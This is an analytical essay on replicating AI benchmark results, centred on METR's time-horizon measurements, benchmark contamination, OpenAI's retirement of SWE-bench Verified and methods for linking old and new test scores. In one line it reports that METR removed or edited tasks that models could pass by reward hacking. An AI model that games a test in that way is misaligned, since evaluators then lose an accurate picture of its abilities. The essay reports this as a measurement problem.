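Evaluators should write down the tolerance before they see the new number, or almost anything can pass as close enough. The published confidence interval can be far too wide to use as the tolerance. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran from about 5 to 66 hours. If another laboratory wrote its own suite of the same size and quality, its estimate would be about as uncertain, and the two could differ nearly sixfold by chance. A replication that allows a sixfold difference would hardly ever fail. The growth rate is a better target because it is estimated from many models.

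An old benchmark can't be used to replicate the result of a new test that measures a different property. A low MMLU score would count as a failed replication of a 12-hour time horizon only if someone had claimed that the result would carry over to multiple-choice questions.

### Remaking ImageNet and a school maths test

The best-known attempt to create new tasks by following an existing test's procedure comes from computer vision. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers compared systems by how often each one chose the right label from 1,000. By 2019, researchers had reused the same test images for so long that the systems might have become tuned to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

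Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the systems ranked in nearly the same order, and each one-point gain on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. If the systems had been tuned to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

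Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that extra difficulty to noise. The 2019 team had matched old and new images by the share of crowd workers who agreed with the label. With about ten workers per image, some poor images scored well by luck, and the new pool contained more poor images. After correcting for this, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

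The remake of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems from 2021, had a different result. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored only slightly lower. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more. This uneven drop suggests that some models had seen the old problems, since harder problems would probably have lowered all the scores by similar amounts.

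*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent equivalent for software. One agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 19% of a new set from 2024 onwards. The new issues came from many more projects and had not been screened by hand, so prior exposure is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Reanalysing METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so others can easily rerun the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's graph from the public data before they fitted their own models. But a rerun could not have exposed the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, because it would have repeated the mistake.

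The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. METR's program was supposed to find the curve that best fitted each system's successes and failures, but it also subtracted the square of the slope from the measure of fit, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallow curve crosses 50% too far to the right for a strong model and too far to the left for a weak one, so the mistake exaggerated the growth of horizons as well as their level. The effect on the long-run growth rate must have been small, however, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and horizons have doubled about 14 times since GPT-2.

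In its note on the mistake, METR then tests how much other reasonable choices would matter by trying 11 alternative ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizon. Forcing all models to share one slope best predicted results on unseen task families, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, adds more noise than information.

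Errors in the human times may matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from the contributor's own task, for which METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

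Such errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times someone overestimated, much as the new ImageNet images included some that crowd workers had happened to favour. To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

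METR's note did not account for people's failed attempts, which have the opposite effect, of 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Correcting for both problems might leave Opus 4.6 near 12 hours, but the agreement would be partly accidental.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect the doubling time far less, because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

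The 80% horizon has replicated less well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates it at about a tenth of METR's figure. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones reduce the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves would raise some 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the two analyses disagree on the level by more than a factor of ten. The lower estimate would still push forecast dates back by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend evenly.

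Changing the definition of the horizon can change its growth rate, however. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors were. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. As a model's reliability curve approaches the human curve, a small improvement can move their crossing point a long way, so a short doubling time is less surprising than it looks. The 1.9-month figure does not contradict METR's seven-month doubling time, because the two describe different quantities.

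### The small sample of timed people

Witkin objects that METR can't say how long a task takes people in general from about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers recruited through its staff's professional networks. The contractors were also paid by the hour, so Witkin suspects they had a reason to work slowly.

The pay scheme gave contractors reasons to work both quickly and slowly. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success and a larger one for beating everyone else's time. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone on $75 an hour would have earned $300 extra for being fastest and $75 extra for taking another hour. A contractor with little chance of being fastest might still have worked slowly for the hourly pay.

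The sample size is a weakness for any single task. If METR's estimate of the variation between people is right, the average of three attempts will be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true time in 80% of cases. These random errors partly average out over many tasks, but a bias shared by the whole group does not. If METR's contractors were twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would need doubling, though the growth rate would stay the same.

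*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* mentions that one of the chart's authors has replied to methodological critics and believes the central findings stand. On the evidence above, the reply defends the growth rate well but the level less well.

The growth rate could be biased if stronger engineers took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical engineer. If the recorded time rose only about eightfold for each tenfold rise in a task's true length, for example, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of about 6.3 months, and METR would have understated the growth.

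### New runs and new tasks from METR's recipe

Rerunning the systems in another laboratory is difficult because METR keeps most of the tasks private. The closest equivalent so far is METR's own move to the Inspect software, after which one model's horizon fell by 17% and another's rose by 34%. An outside rerun is therefore likely to produce horizons that differ by about that much, even if nothing has gone wrong.

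METR has not used its method to build an entirely new suite either, but enlarging the suite in January 2026 changed some models' horizons by more than 50%. Another check is to remove the tasks that models could have seen before. Witkin estimated that almost two thirds of METR's tasks from HCAST, its main source of software tasks, carried some risk of having been seen, and that around a third had public solutions. In the whole January suite, METR counts 34 tasks (about 15%) with public instructions and solutions. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, up for some and down for others. If models had widely memorised those tasks, removing them would have lowered the horizons consistently.

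The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, without the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few optimization tasks in RE-Bench, though it resembles the uneven pattern from GSM1k. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimization tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate, which seems more likely than memorisation. That still makes the level of the horizon less reliable, since an equally sensible choice of tasks would have given a headline figure of about seven hours.

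### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the study of other benchmarks that Rein described. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon in self-driving grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR does not claim that the length of the horizon in one domain applies to others, because it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

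In a comment published by Transformer, the magazine that ran the essay, Witkin denies that these benchmarks provide independent support, because many of the human times are annotators' guesses and AI companies train their models hard for all of the benchmarks. The guesses make the estimated level unreliable, but they could produce the same growth on every benchmark only if they became steadily less accurate as tasks got longer. The objection about training is stronger, because if companies train for every popular benchmark at once, scores can rise together without an equal rise in ability on tasks that nobody trains for.

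Evidence from another organisation's tasks is therefore more useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, with each run limited to 2.5 million tokens. METR's January estimate for the 50% horizon since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

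UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months in February, which means about 5.9 times. A laboratory that had fixed a tolerance of 25% in advance would have reported a failure to replicate METR's figure in November and a success in February. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. UK AISI's results support rapid exponential growth on cyber tasks, but the rate from a short series of models is too unstable to confirm METR's figure precisely.

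### Office tasks and the flat curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested the relationship between task length and success on a much wider range of work. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The first version, in April, covered over 3,000 tasks, and the July revision covers 6,648, with up to two concrete examples of each. For each example, five of 41 models wrote an answer of no more than 700 words.

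People with experience in the job estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard.

The task length at which leading models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. Success depended much less on task length than in METR's data. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original results. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks with the smaller drop, and on about 34% with the larger.

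The difference in slope makes the doubling times hard to compare, because

doubling time = (fall in log-odds when task length doubles) / (rise in log-odds per month)

| | Office tasks | METR's original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when task length doubles | 0.081 | 0.325 |
| Rise in log-odds per month | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 7 months |

The comparison is rough because the monthly rises are calculated from the slopes and doubling times, and the two studies cover different periods. Models improved more than twice as fast on the office tasks when measured by doubling time, but about 50% faster on METR's tasks when measured by the log-odds of success. If the office tasks had METR's slope, the same progress would have given a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10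 percentage points a year.

The horizons themselves are even further apart. Extending the office-task curve for spring 2024 down to 50% gives a horizon of tens of hours. In Lee's list of METR's results, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 (December 2024) had a horizon of 40 minutes. When the curve is this flat, the horizon is also sensitive to small errors in the success rate. At a success rate of 60%, an error of one percentage point changes the corresponding task length by more than 40% on the office tasks, but by only about 9% at METR's slope.

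Mertens and colleagues tried to explain the difference in slope. METR's suite contains very short tasks and theirs doesn't, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length contain errors, which flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, and METR's figures imply a typical error of about a factor of two in its own expert estimates. The kind of job doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was −0.29, about the same as for the whole sample.

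They think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while office tasks are more open-ended. The format may also contribute, because each prompt contained all the information the model needed. A job that takes someone 20 hours because they have to track down facts and colleagues may have been a much shorter one for the model.

### The growth has replicated better than the level

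The claim that time horizons grow exponentially, doubling in months rather than years, has held up well for technical work done in text. The trend remains after changes to the curve, corrections to the human times and the removal of public tasks. It also appears on UK AISI's cyber tasks, which METR did not choose.

The rate has replicated only loosely. Most estimates of the doubling time for this kind of work fall between two and eight months. In a two-year forecast, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 8, while one of four months multiplies it by 64. "Rising Tides" supports rapid progress on a broader set of tasks, but its estimate of 2.7 months should not count as confirming METR's rate.

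The level has not replicated outside METR's suite. Even within it, sensible choices about the analysis and tasks can cut the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than half. When METR left out the public tasks and adjusted for errors in human times, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. That is just inside the original confidence interval, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to give an agent a day-long task.

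### Private tasks, cost and withdrawn models

METR keeps tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. If METR shared the tasks with a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, that laboratory could check the runs and the scoring, but readers would still have to rely on both organisations' description of the tasks.

Replication also takes time and money. One evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, even though it already has the tasks and human completion times. An outsider starting from nothing would also have to time people on the tasks. The 2,529 hours of human work behind the original suite would cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000 at the hourly rates Witkin quotes, before any bonuses. The longest tasks are the most expensive to time, so human times are scarcest for the tasks needed to measure today's models.

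Companies also withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer run them on a new test suite. This weakens claims about growth most, because they need results from models released over several years. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, evaluators have to save detailed results while the model is still available.

### Releasing results item by item

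*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* argues that evaluators should routinely publish the result on every item along with the overall score. A full release would contain each item, the test conditions, the system's response and its score. Every evaluation already produces these records, but most evaluators discard them after calculating the average.

To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, and it records the model's settings. Anyone rerunning a test needs these details, because two laboratories can use the same question with different wording or a different limit on the answer. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so some still have too few models for comparing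 tests.

One objection to publishing test items is that models can train on them. The researchers consider this and the extra work for evaluators manageable. A partial solution for private tests is to publish each task's identifier, human completion time and results without its text. METR's public data already allow this kind of reanalysis, but checking whether a task is faulty or whether a program scored it fairly requires the task itself and a record of what the agent did.

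Releasing more data about the people who were timed would also help, without revealing anything about the tasks. The reanalysis that lowered the 80% horizon had to treat human times as exact because its author did not have all the raw data. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether stronger engineers took the harder tasks. An anonymous label for the person behind each attempt would probably be enough, since researchers could then compare how the same engineer did on tasks of different lengths.

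## Extending a test to harder tasks, or retiring it

The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon was wide because the model failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. Developers of such a test can add harder tasks or retire it. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and again in November. Between those two updates, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Whether to extend a test or retire it depends on what has gone wrong. If the only problem is that the tasks are now too easy, adding harder tasks of the same kind can restore the test's range. If models have seen the answers in training, harder tasks from the same public source will probably leak too.

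### What an extension has to hold fixed

Extending a test means covering a wider range of tasks without changing what its reported number means. For a time horizon, testers must hold four things steady to do this.

The first is the method for making tasks. METR's short tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. If its long tasks were vaguer, systems might fail them for that reason, and the failures would look like an effect of length on the curve. The scoring matters for a similar reason. If a program marks the short tasks and strict human reviewers mark the long ones, the success rate will fall with length even for a system that does equally good work on both.

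The human reference times have to come from the same kind of people for both short and long tasks. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a codebase on the same small issues. If METR used contractors' times for short tasks and maintainers' estimates for long ones, an hour would mean different things at the two ends of the scale.

The last is elicitation effort, the work testers do to get a system's best performance. The scaffold can vary, since METR chooses one to suit each model. The budget can vary too, because a token limit that is generous for a one-hour task could stop an agent halfway through a 100-hour one, and the failure would look like a lack of ability.

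Anchors, the tasks or AI systems common to both versions, help show whether these conditions held. If a system's results on unchanged tasks shift by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the scoring, the software or the elicitation. If a system does better on new 8-hour tasks than on old 8-hour tasks, the new tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest.

The hypothetical system from the worked example has a 50% horizon of 102 minutes and a predicted success rate of 21% on 8-hour tasks. If it succeeded on 45% of the new 8-hour tasks, those tasks alone would give it a horizon of more than six hours, assuming the same slope. Because the system is the same, the difference would mean that the old and new tasks are not on the same scale.

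A system is only useful as an anchor if it passes some of the tasks and fails others. A model with a four-minute horizon will fail almost every 30-hour task, so its results can't show whether some of those tasks are harder than others. The long end of a scale needs strong models as anchors, but these models already pass nearly all of the old tasks. Testers should therefore extend a test early, while the leading systems still fail plenty of the old tasks.

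### Changing one thing at a time

If testers change the tasks and the software together, they can't tell which change moved the score. It is safer to make one change, rerun the same systems and then make the other. In January, METR enlarged its task suite and, at the same time, moved from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. But it also ran three models on every combination of suite and software, so readers can separate the two effects. The table shows the models' 50% time horizons in minutes.

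| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. Someone who changed the suite and the platform one after the other would have seen only one of these figures, depending on which change came first.

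METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software. This fits o3's results on the new suite, where its horizon differs by three minutes between the two programs, but it fits GPT-4o's less well, because changing the software alone cut its horizon on the old suite by a third. Both models scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to Vivaria's scaffold and prompts. Scores differed significantly between the programs on only three tasks, so a few broken tasks probably don't explain the gap.

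Retesting every earlier model on a new version of a test takes a long time. One evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, so redoing all 33 models that had horizons on the first version, one after another, could have taken more than eight months, though familiar models should go faster. METR re-estimated 14 of them. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and several models had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR did test o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the two models, but only with the old software.

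When testers can't afford to rerun everything, a few models spread across the range will reveal most large shifts.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, edited 53 of the others and added 73 new ones. This left only 102 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 (45%) unchanged. Of the edited tasks, 26 received a new human time. Most of the edits and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to pass by reward hacking.

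All the added tasks came from HCAST, METR's existing set of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Although the method for building the suite was nominally the same, METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the better suite worth a slight change in what the number measures.

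The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped make the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the long tasks in the new suite, compared with six in the old one. The timed share fell from 43% to 16%, which weakened the suite's human reference.

METR's estimates of the doubling time, in days, depend on the suite and on where the trend starts.

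| Start of the trend | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 (hybrid) |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their old horizons in the version 1.1 trend. These are the earliest points on the line and strongly influence its slope.

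The trend since 2023 steepened because the time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval is wide enough to allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170 in some form, so the two suites should agree more closely than that.

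The doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the suite. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens it by about a third on either version, while changing the suite shortens it by about a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, treated faster progress as the most relevant news and put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling time of 110 days, and the old suite already gave 109 days for models since 2024, so growth that fast was visible before METR changed the suite. To find out what a new version has changed, readers need the rates from both versions for the same period and, ideally, the same models.

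### The 16-hour ceiling

The extra range was soon too small. In February, a month after the release of version 1.1, METR added Opus 4.6, and by early March, after the regularization correction, the upper end of the model's interval was 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. It put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

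The lower end of that interval is below 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" is not a guaranteed minimum. It is closer to a sign that the result has reached the top of the range the test can measure. Anyone fitting a trend should treat it as a limit, not as a measurement of 16 hours. Plotting every later model at 16 hours would make progress appear to stop at the point where METR ran out of suitable tasks.

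Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the ceiling matters less at higher success rates, because the suite has plenty of room left at 80% success and more at 95%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. METR has many more tasks around that length, and better data on how long they take humans, so the 80% horizon is a reasonable stopgap for comparing leading models.

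It is only a stopgap, however. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so having too few failures on long tasks makes the slope uncertain and affects both. Independent estimates of the 80% horizon have also differed by more than a factor of ten. Requiring 95% success makes the result more sensitive to broken tasks, which is also why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Marcus also complains that METR only looks at jobs of a day or two, while software engineers may oversee projects that last for months. That is a reason to add longer tasks, whatever success rate is used.

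### Why long tasks are scarce

METR arguably added too few long tasks in version 1.1. It added 17, and within months they were no longer enough to measure the leading models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Cotra observed in March that the suite still had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones.

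Longer tasks are hard to write partly because METR wants each task to be self-contained, scorable by a program and hard to divide among several people. Few jobs that last for weeks meet all these conditions. Task writers can relax the conditions to get longer tasks, but then the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than length.

Timing people is also expensive. Two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would add up to 3,200 hours of skilled work. About half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed, so the total could be as high as 6,400 hours. That would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors. One attempt at a 200-hour task would take someone five weeks of full-time work.

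Meanwhile, the tasks need to keep getting longer. Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could create new software tasks from a similar distribution that were hard enough for the agents expected by the end of 2026. By February, agents had attempted very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. A suite of 30-hour tasks might therefore be out of date by the time METR finished timing people on it.

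### Version 2: an extension in part

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published the second version, with tasks of up to 200 hours. METR had formal human timing for only three of the new tasks. The estimated doubling time was 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

There is no sign of a break in the growth rate. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within version 1.1's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. But the interval around the new estimate is wide, from about fivefold to fiftyfold growth a year, so this check is weak and could miss many changes in the meaning of an hour.

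The update looks less favourable when judged by the four conditions. The recipe has changed, since Newsroom America describes the added tasks as more open-ended as well as far longer. The scoring is no longer uniform, because METR's staff judged some of the work, including the designs for new AI evaluations. On those designs, newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", a rating that has no equivalent in hours and belongs on a separate scale. The elicitation is comparable only if older models also get budgets large enough for 200-hour tasks, which would be costly when those models would almost certainly fail.

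The most serious problem is measuring how long the tasks take humans. METR earlier estimated that 80% of experts' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. If that also holds for much longer tasks, a task estimated at 200 hours could easily take anywhere from 50 to 800 hours.

If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the measured growth rate doesn't change, but an error in only the longest tasks does change it. Suppose the recorded times are correct up to 16 hours and twice too long above that. A series of models whose recorded horizon rises from 8 hours to 64 appears to have doubled its horizon three times. The true horizon rose only to 32 hours, which is two doublings, so a true doubling time of 5.4 months would look like 3.6 months. If the experts' estimates for the longest tasks were too short instead, growth would look too slow.

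Up to about 16 hours, version 2 can reasonably count as an extension of version 1.1 if models that took both get similar horizons. Above 16 hours, there are no reliable older results to compare it with, and nearly all the human times are estimates, so it is safer to treat version 2 as a new test that uses the same unit. Wedgwood's clay thermometer had a similar weakness at temperatures too high for mercury thermometers.

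Timing people on more tasks would strengthen the case for a single scale. This could start with a random sample of tasks between 16 and 60 hours, rather than the 200-hour tasks, to test whether the experts' estimates are biased just above the old ceiling. Leading models pass some of the tasks in this range and fail others, so these tasks could serve as anchors.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

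OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. The test also had a role in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "medium" risk level for model autonomy.

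Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 problems that o3 had struggled with and found that 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix, and another 18.8% had tests for features that the issue didn't mention. In one case, the programmer's original fix had dealt with three issues, but the benchmark showed the model only one and tested for all three.

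The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that was not specified in the issue. While working on the problem, the model recalled that a particular release of Django, the software in question, had probably introduced the parameter.

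OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 rounds, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including line numbers, from the problem's identifier alone.

The 31 nearly impossible problems make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. A gain of that size is poor evidence of better engineering because exposure to the problems could account for all of it, although the comparison does not prove that memory caused the gain.

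OpenAI went further and concluded that improvements on the test no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The evidence does not quite support this, because the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorisation adds to a typical score. Some of the gains could still be real. The case for retiring the test is that nobody could tell how much of a gain was real, and adding harder issues from the same public projects would not have solved that.

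### What replaced it

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The same questioning found some contamination there too, but it was much rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after its own audit judged more than a quarter of the public tasks to be broken. It had checked the replacement for contamination, which seemed the most urgent fault in the old test, but had missed the broken tasks. A new test needs at least the same audit as the test it replaces before anyone relies on it.

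No single successor has taken over. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI showed in graphs for the release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. They include Frontier Code 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, but not SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro. Eight of the nine have version numbers, so anyone comparing a later release with GPT-6.2 will need to check that the versions match.

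When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it also pointed to GDPval, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole piece of work. Private tasks are less likely to leak, and using reviewers avoids rigid tests. But this approach is expensive, as OpenAI concedes, and harder for outsiders to replicate.

### When to keep an old test, run both or stop

A saturated test can still serve as a regression check, which shows whether a change has made a system worse. Suppose a company moves its coding agent to a cheaper model and the score on an old benchmark falls from 93% to 85%. That drop is a useful warning, even though a rise from 93% to 94% would mean very little. Contamination limits this use, because a model may keep its score high with memorized fixes while getting worse at new ones.

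A regression check also needs a fixed set-up. The research group Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A difference between scores from before and after that date may come from the scaffold rather than the models. Epoch AI also runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own systems. A model that resolves 400 of the 500 and fails all 16 of the omitted problems would score 80% on the full set and 82.6% on Epoch AI's.

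Old tests are also worth keeping for long trends, because withdrawn models can't be run on new tests. METR still shows version 1.0's horizons for models from 2019 to November 2025 beside the current ones. Once leading systems pass nearly every task, evaluators can keep the old data but stop adding new systems to the trend. The test may still distinguish between smaller or cheaper models, and it remains a reasonable choice for them if its tasks are sound.

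Evaluators should run both tests while a fair number of systems have middling results on each, since those are the results that reveal a change of scale. They should also run both when someone has made a commitment or forecast based on the old test. In January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Version 1.1 cannot settle this forecast because it is unreliable above 16 hours. Version 2 can settle it only if a 24-hour horizon means the same thing as it would have on the old suite. A risk threshold based on SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, so a company needs to restate the threshold for a new test before it drops the old one.

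Evaluators should stop using a test to compare leading systems when most of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test, or when passing increasingly depends on having seen the answer. Better scoring can fix the first problem, but the earlier systems must then be rescored. The second problem is permanent for tasks that are already public. Evaluators should archive a retired test's tasks and scoring program, along with each system's result on every item, because anyone who later wants to connect the old scores to new ones will need them.

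## Putting old and new scores on one scale

After evaluators replace a test, people still want to compare systems that took only the old test with systems that took only the new one. This requires linking, the general name for methods that relate scores on two tests. Exam boards have long had the same problem, because they write new questions every year and universities still want to compare applicants from different years. Specialists in educational testing distinguish several kinds of link, and the kind determines what one can conclude from a converted score.

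### Four kinds of link

Robert Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, and Robert Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, sorted links by how alike the two tests are. Paul Holland and Neil Dorans (2006) later reorganised the list in *Linking and Equating*. Their terms differ somewhat, but the order from strictest to loosest is roughly this:

| Kind of link | What the tests share | School example | AI example |
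|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Construct and reliability, and nearly the same difficulty | Two editions of one entrance exam | Two random halves of MMLU |
| Calibration | Construct, but not difficulty or reliability | Maths tests for neighbouring school years | METR's task suites 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Concordance | Similar constructs and similar reliability | The SAT and the ACT, rival US entrance exams | Perhaps SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro |
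| Prediction | Only a correlation | School grades and university grades | MMLU scores and time horizons |

After equating, a university can ignore which edition of an exam an applicant took. Calibration puts both tests on one scale, but a score from the less reliable test remains less certain. A concordance pairs scores reached by the same share of the students who took both exams. If 10% of them reached a certain SAT score and 10% reached a certain ACT score, the table lists those two scores together. It doesn't show what any one student would have scored on the other exam.

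Prediction estimates a score on one test from a score on another, but only in one direction. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 and a student scores two standard deviations above average on the first. The best prediction for the second is 1.6 standard deviations above average, because some of the high score probably came from luck or from skills the second test doesn't measure. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. A concordance would pair 2 with 2 in both directions.

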